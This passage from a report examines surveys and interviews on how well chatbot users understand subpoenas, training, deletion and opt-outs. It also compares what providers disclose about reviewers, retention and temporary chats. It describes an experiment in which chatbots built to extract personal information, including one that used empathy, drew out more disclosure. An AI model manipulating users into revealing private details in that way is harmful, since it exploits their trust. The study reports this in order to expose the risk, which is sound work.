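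Malki and colleagues got a similar number, 46%, when they asked participants whether they had heard of or considered the authorities obtaining someone's chats as evidence. But 93% of the same participants said they thought it was possible. Similarly, 40% had considered staff reading chats, and 91% thought it possible.

Surveys disagree just as much about how many users know their chats can be used for training. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in 2024 who used chatbots at least weekly, identified by screening 3,270 adults chosen to resemble the UK population. Only 36% knew that a provider could use their inputs to train its models. The table compares these results.

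| Study | People surveyed | What counted as awareness | Legal access to chats | Training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo | US adults, including non-users | Saying they knew the fact | 25% | 47% |
| Kolmogorov Law | US chatbot users | Not being "unaware" | Up to 50% | No figure |
| Grosse and Ebert | Weekly UK users | Saying they knew the fact | No figure | 36% |
| Malki and colleagues | Monthly UK users | Having heard of or considered it | 46% | 76% |
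| Malki and colleagues | Monthly UK users | Thinking it possible | 93% | 99% |

Differences between the samples probably explain some of the variation. But the last two rows describe the same 211 people, so wording alone can double the result. Malki and colleagues also gave participants a short definition of model training at the start, which may have helped them recognise it. Growing awareness over time is unlikely to explain the spread, because DuckDuckGo's survey was the most recent and found less awareness of training than Malki and colleagues did.

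A list like DuckDuckGo's could underestimate what people know. A respondent who had never thought about subpoenas would truthfully say they didn't know about them, but might still answer correctly if asked whether a judge could order OpenAI to hand over a chat. People know that courts can obtain emails and phone records, and could infer that courts can obtain chats too. Someone hurrying through the survey might also choose "none of these".

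DuckDuckGo's survey could also overstate how much people know. It presented all six statements as facts, so it could not catch people who claim to know whatever they read. A better test would mix true and false statements, offer a "not sure" option, and ask people how confident they were. None of these surveys seems to have tested knowledge of legal access this way.

Nearly all of Malki and colleagues' participants could see, when asked, that the authorities might obtain a chat, so it would be wrong to say that users believe this is impossible. But nobody asks users about this while they are typing, so the share who had already considered the possibility is more useful for predicting whether the worker with the payroll files will stop and think about a future lawsuit. In these surveys, that share was about half at most.

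### Mistaken ideas about legal protection

Some users believe that a particular law protects their chats. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans in August and September 2024, all of whom used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven thought that health regulations such as HIPAA covered their conversations. HIPAA is the US law that restricts how doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors may disclose patients' records, and it does not apply to most general-purpose chatbots.

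One woman believed HIPAA covered her ChatGPT conversations because her therapists had always had her sign documents promising confidentiality. She had signed nothing like that for ChatGPT, but said, "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit". Her reasoning was sensible, given her experience with therapists. Even if HIPAA had applied, it would have protected her less than she might have thought, because it allows a clinic to hand over records under a court order.

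Seventeen of the 21 interviewees had only vague ideas about how a provider might store or use what they typed. Thirteen feared that employers, insurers or other outsiders would get hold of their chats, and five mentioned hacking. Like the surveys, these interviews show both distrust and ignorance, here among people who spent about 45 minutes discussing their own chats.

The study doesn't show how common the HIPAA mistake is. Even in a random sample, seven out of 21 users would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a sixth to more than half. The researchers instead recruited from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chose only people who used chatbots for mental health. These users have more reason than most to compare a chatbot to a therapist. The researchers sensibly left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting people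 with a special interest in it.

Interviews can also leave it unclear what people believe. Another participant said he would "definitely" expect chatbots to follow the same laws as a counsellor, because the information was equally sensitive. He may have meant that the law already requires this, or that it should.

### How "should" became "is"

A widely republished statistic has the same ambiguity. In the Kolmogorov Law survey, 67% of respondents said that conversations with AI should have the same legal protection as conversations with lawyers or doctors. This is an opinion about what the law should be, so it doesn't show whether respondents believed they already had that protection.

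*The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*, an article Kolmogorov wrote for the firm, nevertheless presented the 67% as evidence of a "profound misconception". Outlets including the Texas television station KVIA republished it. The Southern Maryland Chronicle said in its own story that the 67% reflected "a common assumption that digital interactions carry inherent privacy". Both articles kept the word "should" when they gave the number, but then interpreted it as a measure of what respondents thought was already true. A reader who remembered only the interpretation would think that two-thirds of users believe their chats are privileged.

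Other answers in the survey make this unlikely. If half of the respondents knew that chats could be subpoenaed, then at least 17% of the whole sample both knew this and wanted legal protection, because the 67% who wanted protection and the 50% who knew about subpoenas add up to 117%. That overlap is at least a quarter of the people who said "should", and it could be much larger. Also, 76% supported regulation that would require AI companies to provide legal privilege, which people would have little reason to want if they thought they already had it.

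*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said exchanges with a chatbot should be legally protected but are not. He would count among the 67% on the firm's question, but he does not share the misconception that these exchanges are already protected.

Some of the 67% probably think their chats are already protected, as seven of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees did. Kolmogorov Law could have found out how many by also asking, for example, whether a court can currently order the disclosure of a chat in which someone asked for legal advice. A person who wants protection but knows it doesn't exist can leave out incriminating details, while someone who thinks their chats are already protected has no reason to.

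### A 76% figure that measured something else

*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports in its abstract that 76% of participants lacked understanding of "the basics of privacy risks" and 27% lacked understanding of how providers handle data. Neither figure seems to measure a lack of understanding.

The researchers recruited 45 people, mostly students and staff from university computer science circles, and analysed the answers of 41. Participants answered questions about a pet, a graduation ceremony or a morning routine, from a simple chatbot and on a form, and then completed a short questionnaire about privacy. One item asked which of three risks they were aware of: disclosing identifying information, being recognised from their writing style, and having their personality profiled. At least one risk was chosen by 95% of participants, and two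 or three by 71%.

The 76% appears to come from a different question, which asked what steps respondents took to protect their privacy when using chatbots. It combines the 32% who reported no steps with the 44% who reported a limited number. The remaining 24% reported two or more. But someone can understand the risks and take only one precaution, such as never typing anything personal.

The 27% figure has a similar problem. In the body of the paper, it is the share of participants who did mention that chatbots store and use data when an open question asked why sharing information with a chatbot might be risky. It is therefore closer to a count of people who knew this than of people who didn't, but it is a poor measure of either, because someone who named a different risk might also have known about storage.

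To protect participants' privacy, Ive and colleagues had ChatGPT write the study's example quotations based on the real answers, so they aren't evidence of how users phrase their fears. The researchers suggest that their participants, who work closely with AI, are probably better informed than the average user. Even if that's true, the 76% measures behaviour rather than knowledge, so it isn't an estimate of how many people misunderstand the privacy of their chats.

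### What users think deletion and opting out do

The strongest evidence that users hold specific false beliefs concerns privacy controls, because researchers compared people's predictions with what providers do. Malki and colleagues showed 211 participants pictures of an invented chatbot's settings page and asked when various things would happen after a user deleted their chats. Participants chose from six answers ranging from "immediately" to "never".

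Participants were right that they would lose access to their chat history as soon as they deleted it. But 76% also thought the provider would immediately delete it for good, and another 12% thought this would happen within days. OpenAI's standard period is up to 30 days. Only 5% thought the provider would never delete the chats. The error would be harmless to most users, but the worker who deletes a chat about payroll files on the day the employer threatens to sue may wrongly think there is nothing left to preserve.

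About 43% of participants also expected deletion to remove the patterns that the model had learned from their chats, either immediately or within days, while 47% correctly said that these patterns would never disappear. When asked about opting out of training, 54% correctly answered that the provider would stop using their data in future but that the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought that opting out would remove past learning too, and 10% thought that the provider would continue to train on their data anyway.

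The last group were wrong about what the setting is supposed to do, but their answer may reflect distrust of the company rather than confusion about the technology. Any quiz about privacy controls has this problem, because someone who thinks companies ignore their own settings will get the same score as someone who misread the label.

Malki and colleagues used a small sample from Prolific, in which 71% of participants had a university degree. One of the five authors worked for Google, which makes one of the chatbots that participants used. The invented settings page prevented people's feelings about a brand from affecting their answers, but it also means that the correct retention period depends on the real product chosen for comparison. Still, small changes to the sample or the benchmark would not reverse the finding that nearly nine in ten people expected permanent deletion within days.

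Users may get these questions wrong because they misunderstand how a chatbot works. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, an early interview study of ChatGPT users, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that some imagined the chatbot as a kind of search engine. If it were one, deleting a chat would remove it from the material the chatbot searches, but deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it in training. Many users also don't know that an opt-out exists. Only 14% of Grosse and Ebert's weekly users and 29% of Malki and colleagues' participants knew.

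People are also poor judges of how much a chat reveals to its readers. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight personal attributes, such as age, location or income, an AI model could infer from each. Participants did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to stop the model from inferring the attribute, they succeeded 28% of the time. The texts imitated online comments, and real chats might be easier or harder to judge. But the result suggests that users who remove their names could still overestimate how anonymous they are to a reviewer or to anyone searching chats with AI.

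### What users get right, get wrong and have not been asked

| | Belief or question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly right** | Chats are sensitive | 82% of US ChatGPT users agreed (Tran and colleagues) |
| | Chats may not stay private | Average agreement that they will was 40 out of 100, with a large minority probably expecting privacy (Tran and colleagues) |
| | Staff and the authorities could obtain chats | Over 90% of UK users thought each possible when asked, but fewer than half had considered either before (Malki and colleagues) |
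| **Often wrong or unaware** | Courts and police can subpoena chats | 25% of US adults knew (DuckDuckGo); half of US users were unaware (Kolmogorov Law) |
| | Health-privacy law covers chats about mental health | 7 of 21 interviewees thought so; the true share is unknown (Kwesi and colleagues) |
| | Deleting a chat erases it permanently at once | 76% thought so (Malki and colleagues) |
| | Opting out of training removes what the model has learned | 36% thought so (Malki and colleagues) |
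| | A model can infer personal details that a text never states | Participants did little better than chance at guessing which ones (Wang and colleagues) |
| **Asked, but without a separate published figure** | Employers can access work accounts, and chats can become public in a lawsuit | Part of the list of six facts (DuckDuckGo) |
| **Not asked in these studies** | Is a chat about a legal problem privileged today? | Kolmogorov Law asked only whether it should be |
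| | Can a provider report a user to the police without a court order? | No figure |
| | How long does a provider keep a temporary chat? | No figure |
| | Can an opponent in a lawsuit demand chats directly from the user? | No figure |

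## Why do people confide in chatbots they do not fully trust?

ChatGPT users tend to rate their chats as sensitive and doubt that the chats will stay private, yet many type in their diagnoses, debts and family quarrels. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between stated concerns and behaviour the privacy paradox.

People may confide in chatbots they do not fully trust partly because they are dealing with both a program that answers patiently and a company that keeps a copy of the chat. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled Americans about what they told chatbots about their disabilities. Participants applied opposite standards to the same disclosure depending on whether they were thinking of the program or the company, which also affected whether they told a chatbot more or less than they would tell a person. Taheri and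 colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the images went to a technology company, 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI.

### No human to judge them

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and to rate an AI chatbot and a human as possible listeners. About two-thirds chose to tell the chatbot. On average, participants expected it to be much less judgmental than the human (effect size 0.71) but only slightly more confidential (0.17). Expectations about judgment also predicted their choice better than expectations about confidentiality did. Each unit by which someone rated one listener as less judgmental than the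 other multiplied the odds of choosing that listener by 2.25, compared with 1.36 for each unit by which they rated it as more confidential.

So people can prefer a chatbot without thinking it keeps secrets especially well. But the human in this study was a stranger, and participants might have rated a friend or a doctor differently. Their fear of judgment was also partly mistaken, since those who then talked to a human for five minutes found their partner far less judgmental than they had expected.

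Users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, describe the same relief. One interviewee in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) said, "I don't have to be on guard with it." Letting their guard down makes sense if the only danger is the listener's reaction, but a person can still read and judge the chat later, as happened when defence lawyers made public the 14-year-old's question about a million-dollar settlement.

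### An attentive manner

The evidence is mixed on whether people tell less to chatbots that seem more human, as they presumably would if they confided in chatbots only because no human is involved. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) cites an experiment in which people more readily disclosed shame to a disembodied voice than to a computer character with a body or a human interviewer. But *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which human-like features increased trust and disclosure.

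People may confide in a chatbot because it seems attentive without seeming to be a person. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most thought a chatbot could not feel what they felt or care about them. Yet almost all said they told it more when it seemed empathetic, because it appeared to understand them, remembered details and acknowledged their feelings. One had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death.

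People responded differently to the idea that chatbots lack real feelings. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because he would not feel embarrassed in front of a computer program, while a woman said she would be less open about her trauma if the chatbot seemed robotic. A few participants assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their data better, although users cannot tell from a chatbot's tone how long its provider keeps chats or who can read them. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy during these conversations.

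Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy, and relied on participants' own accounts of how much they shared. A randomised experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of four kinds of chatbot. One behaved normally. The others tried to collect personal information, one by asking openly, one by helping first and then asking, and one by being empathetic and reciprocal.

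All three kinds of chatbot drew out more personal information than the ordinary one. Those that asked openly or helped first collected the most, but participants considered them riskier and gave them false answers more often. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of those two kinds and only four to the empathetic kind, which participants trusted as much as the ordinary chatbot.

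According to the paper's abstract, social strategies are the most effective, but this is true only if effectiveness includes avoiding suspicion. The experiment doesn't show that empathy alone makes people reveal more. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal information, while the other three asked about equally often, so people may have told the empathetic one more than the ordinary one simply because it asked. Its empathetic manner seems to have made the questions feel acceptable.

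Conversation itself may also encourage people to disclose more. When Zhan and colleagues asked for personal details on a form before the chat, 24% of people provided any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three information-seeking chatbots.

Mainstream chatbots ask follow-up questions too, even if nobody designed them to extract personal data. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, a man described telling Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he missed his dead brother. The chatbot asked about the brother. "He wanted to know everything," the man said of it, and he shared many memories.

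### Do people reveal more as a chat goes on?

If a chatbot's attentive manner gradually makes people less guarded, they should reveal more later in a conversation. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 100,342 real chats, 87% of them from ChatGPT and the rest from Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. They collected the chats in August 2025 from links that users had created to share them and that search engines had indexed or public archives had saved.

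The researchers kept only the users' side of each conversation. They first used software to replace easily recognised details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders. They then used an AI model running on their own computer to look for less obvious disclosures, such as a health condition or an employer, and to rate how sensitive and identifying each one was.

About 8% of the chats contained private information, most often a location. Among the 2,036 chats long enough for the researchers to split into parts, the share was 20%. This could be because longer chats give people more chances to disclose something.

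The timing is more interesting. The researchers divided each long chat into quarters by number of messages and counted 1,182 disclosures in 407 chats:

| Part of the conversation | Share of private disclosures |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 12.6% |
| Second quarter | 12.1% |
| Third quarter | 15.3% |
| Final quarter | 60.0% |

Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may lose awareness of privacy as a conversation deepens, but acknowledge that the task could produce the same pattern. Someone drafting a complaint to a landlord might first discuss the problem in general terms, and give names, dates and an address only for the final version. The data fit this explanation at least as well, because disclosures stayed almost flat for the first three quarters of the conversation and then jumped, whereas growing intimacy would probably produce a steady rise.

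The researchers' measure of position may also have exaggerated the jump. They divided each message's position by the number of messages in the chat. Depending on how they numbered the messages, if a chat was just one long pasted document, all its disclosures could count toward the final quarter. A few chats with many disclosures each could also strongly affect the total.

When three privacy experts checked 200 chats, they found that the detector had missed 31 of the 100 they judged to contain private information and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. These errors make the 8% figure uncertain, but they would create a late jump only if they were concentrated in particular parts of the conversation. The sample also includes only chats that people chose to share by link, so it probably leaves out many of the most intimate ones.

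### Wrong ideas about how the system works

People may also confide because they misunderstand where their words go. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* interviewed 19 users in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and asked them to draw what happened to their messages. Four treated the process as magic or a black box, and eight imagined a search through the internet or a database. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model that produces an answer word by word.

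Their ideas about training were more directly relevant to privacy. Ten understood that a model could learn from what they typed and use it in later answers, though two of the ten thought this would affect only the answers they themselves received. Another eight thought the company used their messages only to judge whether the model's answers were good. People in this second group struggled to imagine a leak. One could not see how a zip code she had typed might affect a future answer.

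These proportions are probably out of date, since three-quarters of the UK users whom Malki and colleagues later surveyed had at least considered that chats might be used for training. But mistaken beliefs can still encourage disclosure by hiding a risk. Seven of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees, for example, thought that health-privacy law covered their chats. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a similar result from a study of 846 adults in China. Many were very concerned about privacy but told a chatbot about their health anyway, because it was convenient and they believed, sometimes wrongly, that it would keep what they said confidential.

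Others may think that nobody would be interested in their lives. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest remarks in the 2023 interviews are about whether anyone could identify the user. One woman compared telling ChatGPT which city she lived in to "saying I live on the earth", and another assumed that the model would separate what it remembered from her identity.

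You can reasonably assume that a stranger choosing chats at random would have no interest in yours, but that assumption is much less reasonable once someone has a motive to look for you in particular. The employer's lawyers would care about the worker's story of the payroll files, even though hardly anyone else would.

### Resignation, and help that is hard to find elsewhere

Nine of the 19 people interviewed in 2023 justified sharing personal information partly by saying that other companies or institutions already had it. One said she took the same risk by using Instagram or Facebook. Mollaeefar and colleagues cite a survey of 695 South Korean undergraduates who used ChatGPT, which found similar weariness and hopelessness about privacy.

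This reasoning works for facts that are available elsewhere, such as a person's age or home town, but works badly for confessions. The employer may already know the worker's address and job history, but no social media profile contains the worker's account of taking the files or question about whether it was a crime.

Other people think the help is worth the risk. Eight of the 19 participants accepted a loss of privacy in return for what ChatGPT could do, and one called this "a fair game". A woman who wanted advice on her résumé pointed out that ChatGPT could not give it without seeing her work history. Another participant considered asking about his family's finances but never felt comfortable giving the figures. He gave only general information, got less useful advice and ended the conversation.

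The trade is more attractive to people with few alternatives. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. All 18 gave an initial interview, and some also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a final interview. Some had lost their insurance or faced waits of several months for a therapist. One said they could not afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced price an online service offered. Others had friends but did not want to burden them.

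Many of these people knew about the risks. Some used temporary chats, or chose Claude because they thought it had better privacy protections. However, people who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. One participant was resigned to companies using her data whatever she did, and wanted to get something in return.

Vecchione and colleagues conclude that users lack options more than information, and that disclosure rules can't give them access to a therapist. This is persuasive for the people they studied, but they recruited only active users, which excluded anyone who had already left because of privacy fears. With 18 participants, they also could not rule out a moderate link between knowledge and caution.

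Their interviews also suggest that people do not always make a deliberate trade. Most participants began with work, school or planning and drifted into personal matters. One did not remember how this had started. Someone who gradually moves from editing emails to discussing a marriage may never weigh the benefits against the risks.

### When the screen misled people about their audience

In 2025, two products led some users to publish chats that they seem to have thought only a few people, or nobody, would see. ChatGPT let users share a conversation by creating a web link to it. The screen for creating the link had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller text underneath that the chat could appear in web searches. A user who didn't read the note might have thought the recipient couldn't open the link unless the box was ticked.

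At the end of July, journalists reported that Google searches were turning up ChatGPT conversations about topics like mental health and relationships. OpenAI quickly removed the checkbox, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and worked to get the conversations out of search results. Taking a page out of search results does not delete copies others have saved. Mollaeefar and colleagues still collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT links that August, along with thousands from Gemini and Copilot, though they report that the links no longer work.

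The Meta AI app, released in April 2025, had a public Discover feed where people could browse other users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. Chats stayed private unless the user pressed a share button and then a post button. By June, reporters had found posts there in which people asked about medical conditions, legal trouble and family problems, sometimes under their real names or recognisable profiles. Meta then added a warning that posts were public and that users should avoid sharing personal or sensitive information.

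Pressing a button labelled "share" shows only that a user intended to share with somebody, though both companies could say that users took deliberate steps to do so. Mollaeefar and colleagues take the public backlash as a sign that users had not understood how widely available their chats would be. The chats' contents support this, since few people would knowingly publish a medical question under their own name. But neither the backlash nor the contents shows how many users were mistaken, and some were probably joking or happy to have an audience.

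### Does confiding despite worry prove a misunderstanding?

Legal scholars such as Daniel Solove argue that the privacy paradox is not a paradox. Surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, but when people decide whether to share particular information, they weigh a specific risk against a specific benefit. A person can dislike OpenAI keeping their chats, understand that it does, and still decide that advice about a frightening symptom is worth it.

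Confiding in a chatbot does not by itself prove that people understand or misunderstand the privacy risk. Better evidence comes from what they do after learning the facts, and from whether they share less when the risk is greater.

The 2023 interviews provide a small test of the first kind. The researchers explained to 16 participants that a model can memorise its training data and reveal it to others. Twelve remained unconcerned, often because they thought they had shared nothing sensitive. Four became more worried, and three of these said they might change what they shared. Ignorance of this risk therefore seemed to influence the behaviour of only a few participants. Some of the unconcerned may have misunderstood the risk, since two still believed the company used their messages only to rate the model's answers. The test also relied on what participants said they would do, and it concerned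 leaks from a model, not lawsuits.

The precautions people take suggest that they are weighing the risks. Fifteen of the 19 had removed or disguised personal details, or asked only for general advice. The people who lied to Zhan and colleagues' pushier chatbots were also protecting themselves. But participants in that experiment considered the empathetic chatbot less risky, even though the same researchers received the data. Its manner made disclosure feel less dangerous without making it safer, so it is hard to call the choice to confide in it well informed.

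Chats that users published by accident are stronger evidence that people misunderstand who can read their words. Someone seeking medical advice could have gotten it in a private chat and gained nothing by letting strangers read the question. That people regretted sharing once they learned who could read the chat suggests they never agreed to that audience.

A user can also understand one risk and miss another. A worker who tells ChatGPT about their employer's payroll files might know that OpenAI could train on the chat, and accept this in return for a quick answer at night, without realizing that the employer's lawyers might obtain it too. To find out how common this is, researchers could tell a random half of users that an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain their chats, then compare what each half types about a real dispute.

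## What do the products tell users, and where do they say it?

OpenAI discloses that its staff may read ChatGPT conversations and that a court can demand them, so a worker could learn both facts before typing in the payroll story. But OpenAI doesn't put this information beside the text box, where providers usually show only an accuracy disclaimer. Providers put most of their privacy information on help pages and in privacy policies, so users have to leave the chat to read it.

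Two studies examined these disclosures. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened new accounts and collected the policies linked from the sign-up screens, chat window and settings.

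Christakis examined screens as well as documents for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and captured all the material between 1 and 23 February 2026. Both studies cover what companies state in public, so they cannot show what the companies do with chats internally.

### A trail of documents

At nearly every company, King and colleagues found side pages with facts about chat data that were missing from the main privacy policy. To piece together OpenAI's rules, they needed six documents: the privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four help pages.

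Amazon's privacy policies did not mention training AI on chats, but small print in the chat window of its Nova chatbot said that Amazon might review and keep users' conversations and use them to improve its AI models.

A few of the side pages in the study were linked directly from the chat window and written in plainer language than the main policy. But companies usually email customers only about substantial changes to the main policy, so a side page can change without users hearing about it. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI's help page on consumer data was labeled "Updated: 6 hours ago", which shows when the page changed but not what changed.

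The researchers themselves found the documents hard to work with. For example, their paper criticises Google for not giving users a clear way to opt out of training, but one of its tables credits Google with an opt-out. Google's current help page describes one, a setting called Keep activity.

### The providers compared

The table gives each provider's position and, in brackets, where the provider states it. Each row has its own date because these texts change often. A dash means neither study covered the point.

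| Provider and date | Trains on chats by default? | Can staff or contractors read chats? | What remains after deletion? | Advertising | Disclosure to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August–December 2026 | Yes (settings, help page) | Yes (help page) | A copy for up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons (help page) | Ads on two US plans, personalised by default as of February 2026 (settings, help page) | Yes (privacy policy, law-enforcement policy) |
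| Gemini, October 2026 | Yes, while Keep activity is on (settings, help page) | Yes (help page) | Reviewed chats for up to three years (help page) | Does not use chats to show ads (help page) | Yes (help page, under European law) |
| Claude, February 2026 | Yes (sign-up, settings) | Yes (help page) | A copy for up to 30 days; flagged chats for up to two years (help page) | No ads (company blog) | Publishes counts of requests (transparency report) |
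| Grok, February 2026 | Yes (settings, help page) | Yes (help page, policy) | A copy for up to 30 days (help page) | No ads found in chats; no sharing of data for targeted ads (policy) | Yes (policy) |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | May train; default unclear (policy) | Yes (policy) | No clear period (policy) | No targeted ads (policy) | – |
| Meta AI, May 2025 | Yes, with no clear opt-out (AI privacy page) | Yes, according to press interviews with contractors | No fixed limit (policy) | – | – |
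| Copilot, May 2025 | Yes, except for users under 18 (policy) | – | – | – | – |

Christakis concludes that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default. This holds for six of the seven products in the table but slightly overstates his evidence on DeepSeek, whose policy allows training and mentions an opt-out but doesn't make clear how the setting works.

Training is also the easiest of these subjects to come across inside a product, because there is usually a setting for it. Human review, retention after deletion and disclosure to authorities mostly appear on help pages and in policies, though they matter more than training to someone worried about a lawsuit.

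Of the six developers whose policies King and colleagues reviewed, only Microsoft said it removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses before training. Others may do the same, but a user reading their policies in May 2025 could not have known. OpenAI now says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but it doesn't list what it removes.

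### The warning about reviewers

Google asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information "that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, a summary for privacy professionals, Christakis calls this a prominent warning in the interface consumers see and finds nothing like it in the other four products. He considers it a benchmark because it turns a fact about the company into advice about what to type.

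The warning is more useful for privacy than an accuracy disclaimer, but the page Christakis cites for it is the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, on Google's support site. The notice dated 13 October 2026 still included the warning. A person could use Gemini for months without opening that page, so the warning is arguably not part of the interface.

OpenAI similarly asks people on its help page not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". King and colleagues had already found such advice from both companies in 2025, so the gap between Google and OpenAI seems smaller than Christakis suggests.

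Meta AI users had less warning that people might read their chats. King and colleagues found that only Google's and OpenAI's policies discussed people reading chats for model training. But they cite interviews in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

### Opt-outs with exceptions

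OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists five steps for stopping training on future chats: opening the profile menu, selecting Settings, selecting Data Controls, finding "Improve the model for everyone", and turning it off. In February 2026, the equivalent took three steps in Claude and four in Grok when used through the social network X. Grok's own website had separate controls. None of these paths is long, but users will only look for the switch if they know training is on, and most of the UK users in the surveys described earlier didn't know an opt-out existed.

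King and colleagues argue that OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", makes people feel guilty about refusing, which they call "guiltshaming". They analysed documents and did not test how users react, so the guilt is speculative. A simpler and stronger objection is that the label describes a benefit and leaves out what the user gives up. A label such as "Let OpenAI train on my chats" would be just as short.

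Even after a user turns the switch off, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, as the first section explained. Suppose the worker has opted out, gets a useless reply about the payroll files and clicks thumbs-down. The click appears to rate only that reply, but it also lets OpenAI train on everything the worker typed before it.

Christakis found the same exception at xAI, which explained it on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out. He counts "at least two" providers with this rule, and Google's current rules make it three. Google also takes more in one respect. When a user with Keep activity turned off sends feedback, Google may collect the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads or material from connected apps. Reviewers read this feedback, so a user who complains about a recipe could also send them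 a conversation about a divorce from the same morning.

Providers need examples of bad answers to fix them, and someone who reports a fault might expect an engineer to look at the exchange. But a thumbs-down takes less than a second, and the user has already opted out of training in the settings. A short message when they click would let people decide whether reporting the fault is worth sharing the exchange.

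Other exceptions apply even if the user never sends feedback. If Anthropic's safety software flags a chat, the company may use it to improve its safety models, whatever the user chose. Google says Gemini's settings don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

Since January 2026, X's terms have given the company a licence to use people's prompts and Grok's answers "for any purpose", including training. To Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out. It might not, because a company can hold a broad licence and still promise in its settings to use less than the licence allows. But users have no easy way to tell whether the terms or the settings would prevail in a dispute.

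### Opt-outs tied to something else

OpenAI users who opt out of training lose nothing visible. Their old chats stay in the history, and the company states that there are no restrictions.

Gemini's "Keep activity" setting controls both history and training. If it is on, Google saves chats to the user's account, deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and may train on them. If it is off, new chats don't appear in the saved activity and Google doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. The user also loses access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace (Gmail and Google Docs).

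A person using Gemini to manage a long illness has to choose between keeping a record they can return to and keeping their symptoms out of training. Someone who leaves the Keep activity setting on to keep the record hasn't necessarily agreed to the training meaningfully. If many Gemini users leave it on, that is poor evidence that they are happy for Google to train on their chats.

As of February 2026, users who let Anthropic train on their data also let it keep that data in its back-end systems for up to five years, instead of the 30 days that otherwise applied.

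The five-year retention period probably matters less in a lawsuit than it sounds. An employer's lawyers would ask for the chats in the user's account, which stay there either way. If the user deletes a chat, the deletion overrides the five-year period. The extra years mainly affect copies in systems such as training pipelines, where Anthropic has removed identifying details from the chats. Still, someone who only means to help improve a chatbot is unlikely to guess that the same switch affects how long the company stores anything.

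### What a temporary chat promises

Four of the five products in Christakis's study have a mode for conversations that people don't want to save. OpenAI and Google call it a temporary chat, Anthropic calls it incognito, and xAI calls it private. The providers promise to keep these conversations out of the visible history and not to train on them.

"Temporary" describes the copy of a chat that the user can see. The provider can keep its own copy longer, for up to 30 days at OpenAI and up to 72 hours at Google. xAI keeps its copy for about 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Google uses the most recent 24 hours of the chat as context for its answers, and keeps the rest partly in case its systems fail.

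According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before they send the first message of a temporary chat, and a personalised chat can use existing memories. If ChatGPT has saved a memory about the quarrel over overtime, it could bring up the quarrel in a chat that the worker opened to get away from it. That wouldn't give OpenAI any new information, but it could alarm the worker or anyone looking over the worker's shoulder.

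These modes reduce risk, because a chat that OpenAI deletes after 30 days will normally be gone by the time a lawsuit reaches discovery, which may be months or years after the events. They offer less protection against quick action, such as a preservation request from the police the following week. "Incognito" and "private" are the more misleading names, because they suggest that nobody knows who is typing or that nobody else can read the chat.

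### Anthropic's 2025 consent screen

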